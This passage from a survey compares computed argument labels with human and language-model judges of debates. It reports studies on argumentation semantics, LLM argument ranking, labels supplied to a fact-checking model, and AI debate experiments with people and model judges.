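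Their coherence measure is more useful here. An answer is coherent if it fits the student's own answers about the argument's attackers. For example, a student who rejects every attacker of an argument should accept the argument, and a student who accepts an attacker should reject it. The students' answers were coherent 86.7% of the time. On a finite acyclic graph, someone whose answers are all coherent must label every argument correctly, by the same induction on height that proves the labelling is unique.

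If a person gave coherent answers at this rate on the bridge tree, and slips were independent, all six answers would be coherent in about 42% of cases. This rough estimate may be too high because most of the students' answers came from graphs with cycles, where "undecided" is often both coherent and easy to choose.

The two studies also differ on which semantics people follow when the semantics disagree. In the 2018 study, preferred and CF2 semantics predicted people's answers better than grounded semantics. In the 2019 study, grounded semantics did as well as CF2 and better than preferred semantics. Cramer and Guillaume think that the harder task in 2019 led more students to choose "undecided" whenever they had doubts.

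Even a clear result would not show which semantics a judge ought to use. Bezou Vrakatseli and colleagues point out that people reason badly about probabilities, but that this is no reason to give up probability theory. Agreeing with a semantics also does not make someone right about the world, and in the treasure island example there is no fact to check an answer against.

### Ranking arguments without seeing the graph

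*Can LLMs Judge Debates?* tested four language models from 2024: GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet, Command R+ and Llama 3 70B. The models read each debate as a numbered list of arguments, without being told which arguments attacked or supported which, and ranked the arguments by strength. The debates came from DebatePedia and from the three acts of the jury play *Twelve Angry Men*. The debate graphs contain 325 arguments and 303 links, with no cycles.

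The researchers compared each ranking with one from QuAD, a numerical semantics. Every argument starts at 0.5. Supporters raise its score and attackers lower it, and stronger ones have more effect. The researchers measured agreement with Spearman's correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones.

With a plain instruction, the average correlation was 0.11 on both sets of debates. With three worked examples that reasoned step by step, it rose to 0.46 on DebatePedia and 0.35 on the play. Three things affected the results:

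- **Length.** With the worked examples, the correlation was 0.43 on the act with 11 arguments, but 0.28 and 0.33 on the acts with 33 and 39.
- **Order.** The researchers rearranged the arguments without changing the graph and tested Llama 3 70B again. With the worked examples, its correlation fell from 0.45 to 0.34 on DebatePedia and from 0.35 to 0.17 on the play. The labels of a graph don't depend on the order in which anyone lists its arguments.
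- **Model size.** Among three Llama models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, larger models did better. DeepSeek R1, a still larger model trained for step-by-step reasoning, did worse than all four of the original models on DebatePedia, partly because it often broke the required output format.

Larger models and better instructions helped, so current models may do much better. The order effect is more worrying for AI debate, because debaters choose when to make each point.

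A model could correlate poorly with QuAD and still get the labels right. QuAD counts supports as well as attacks and, like the simpler numerical rule discussed earlier, can rank a claim labelled in below one labelled out. A judge who ranked arguments by their labels would therefore disagree with QuAD too.

The researchers also asked the models to list the links between the arguments, which is closer to what a labelling program needs. A link counted as correct only if the model named both arguments, the direction and the type. They scored the lists with F1, which combines the share of listed links that are correct with the share of real links that the model found. A perfect score is 1. With three worked examples, the average F1 was 0.71 on DebatePedia and 0.56 on the play. Without examples, the averages were 0.31 and 0.36.

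### Labels computed outside the model

A program can compute the labels and pass them to a model that makes the final decision. Han and colleagues tested this with their method for checking claims against web passages. When two passages conflict, the more credible one attacks the other. A program finds the grounded extension, and the language model DeepSeek-V4-Flash then answers the question after reading all the passages, their credibility scores and a list of the accepted ones.

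They tried giving the model the scores and labels for every question, and also only when the grounded extension left out at least one passage. The table shows the percentage of correct answers:

| Dataset | Passages | Passages alone | Scores and labels for every question | Scores and labels only if a passage is left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CONFACT | 5 | 76.9 | 79.1 | 77.1 |
| CONFACT | 10 | 78.2 | 80.3 | 78.4 |
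| AVeriTeC | 5 | 76.5 | 75.9 | 78.0 |
| AVeriTeC | 10 | 78.0 | 77.9 | 80.5 |
| DeepFact-Bench | 5 | 84.4 | 81.0 | 87.5 |
| DeepFact-Bench | 10 | 83.0 | 82.0 | 84.0 |

Adding the scores and labels to every question helped on CONFACT and hurt on the other two datasets. Adding them only when they made a distinction helped in all six cases, by 0.2 to 3.1 points. Judging by the percentages, AVeriTeC and DeepFact-Bench seem to have had about 200 questions each, so a gain of 1.5 points is about three more correct answers. Han and colleagues also chose the selective version after seeing results on these datasets, so it still needs a test on new questions.

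They then tested the scores and labels separately and together on CONFACT with ten passages. The model got 78.2% right with neither, 78.5% with the scores alone, 76.7% with the labels alone and 80.3% with both. The grounded extension's labels alone slightly lowered accuracy, possibly because a list of accepted passages doesn't show how close the credibility scores were. An attack by a passage rated 0.62 affects the labels in the same way whether its target is rated 0.60 or 0.10.

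On their 2,186 questions about debates, Han and colleagues compared several ways of using the same machine-written arguments, in trees with two levels below the outcome:

- A model that read only the arguments got 73.9% right.
- A model that also saw the tree, the strength of every argument and link, and another model's first estimate of the outcome got 75.1%.
- A program that combined the same information with a numerical semantics got 78.4%.

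The first estimate alone was right 77.0% of the time, so the tree and the program together added only 1.4 points. Where that estimate had a confidence of at least 80%, the program corrected 25 mistakes and made 33 new ones. A model that received grounded labels together with credibility scores did less well on these questions, with 75.4% correct.

An audience may vote for the side with the weaker arguments, in which case a method that labelled every argument correctly would pick the wrong winner.

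### People and models judging debates about facts

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* measured whether judges ended up choosing the true statement from a pair. The researchers wrote pairs of statements, one true and one false, on 100 subtopics in science and technology that most people know little about, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended the opposing statements in turns of at most 100 words. Judges chose a statement before reading the debate and again afterwards.

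Five experiments involved 507 people. In the basic debate experiment, each person judged one debate, and the share who chose the true statement rose from 41.3% (38 of 92 people) to 57.6% (53 of 92). The starting share was low partly because the researchers balanced the sample so that about half of the people began with a false belief about the general topic. The improvement was statistically significant, but the margin of error on 57.6% is about ten points either way, which includes the 50% expected from guessing. When a single AI system argued for one answer and the judge could ask it questions, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

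The table shows how several model judges did when the researchers gave them no beliefs to hold:

| Judge | Correct before the debate (%) | Correct after the debate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8 | 90.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9 | 96.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8 | 91.3 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4 | 84.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3 | 78.9 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3 | 47.5 |

Only the rise for GPT-5.2 and the fall for Gemma-3-4B were statistically significant. The larger models already knew most of the answers, so debate could help them much less than it could help people. To make the comparison fairer, the researchers instructed models to hold a true or a false belief about each topic. With these instructions, debate raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 50.3% to 60.1%, about as good a result as people's, while Claude Sonnet 4's went from 52.3% to 50.8%. Claude judges told to hold a false belief chose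 the true statement 13.1% of the time before debate and 8.1% after. A model instructed to believe something may resist evidence differently from a person who happens to be wrong, so these results may not carry over to a model's own mistakes.

Majority voting helped people, and the accuracy of their group decisions rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. Letting them discuss the debate with each other afterwards did not improve accuracy further. Increasing a panel of Claude Sonnet 4 copies from three judges to seven did not significantly improve accuracy, as we would expect if the copies share the same biases.

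The study did not use attack graphs, so when a judge chose the wrong statement, it can't show whether they lost track of which objections had been answered or believed a false claim about aircraft.

### Reading the transcript or labelling the tree

Reaching a verdict requires deciding which statements attack which, whether the unanswered claims are true, and what follows for the root. A judge who reads the transcript makes all these decisions at once and reports only the verdict. Mutual attacks, prior beliefs, the order of the arguments and refuted objections can all affect the verdict without the judge noticing.

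A program can label a finite argument tree without error, and experiments by Han and colleagues suggest how much this helps. Their program beat a model that read the same tree by 3.3 points, although it used a numerical semantics instead of labels. The experiments also compared ways of building the tree. An earlier method, in which a model makes up its own arguments for and against an outcome, got 64.6% of the debate questions right. Han and colleagues based the arguments on what the speakers had said, and their method got 72.4% with the same kind of scoring and no first estimate of the outcome. This 7.8-point gain is more than twice the gain from computing the result exactly.

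Small errors in the tree can change a verdict. Suppose a model reads the council's discussion, finds each of the five attacks in the bridge tree with an independent probability of 0.7, and invents none. The claim that the bridge can reopen (c) should be out, and a program working from the model's tree labels it out about 65% of the time. Some of these verdicts are correct only by luck, for example when the model misses the reply about the register and the complaint about the engineer's licence succeeds. If the model finds each attack with probability 0.9, the verdict is right about 84% of the time. An invented attack can do as much harm as a missing one, since a single false objection to the photographs would reverse the label of c.

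These errors are easier to find than a reader's because the tree is written down. A council member who doubts the verdict can look up the attack from r on q and ask whether the photographs show water over the deck. Others can check a reader's reasoning this way only if the reader writes it out, and even then the written reasons may not be the ones that led to the reader's verdict.

A reader also has an advantage over the labels, which treat every successful reply as decisive. Suppose that a claim has faced ten objections, and the reply to each is independently sound with probability 0.9. The claim is labeled in, but the chance that all ten replies are sound is only 35%. A judge who trusts the claim less after the objections is then better calibrated than one who relies on the label. But lowering trust is a mistake when a debater raised baseless objections only to create doubt. To tell these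 cases apart, the judge has to assess the objections and replies themselves, because neither the labels nor a habit of discounting disputed claims distinguishes them.

The two methods also differ when neither side clearly has the last word. In the debates about science and technology, both sides wrote each turn at the same time, so both closing statements went unanswered. A reader can still pick a side, but a labelling program first needs someone to decide whether the closing statements attack each other. If they do, the result may be a tie like the one between Alaska and Bali, and the program then needs a tie-breaking rule to name a winner.
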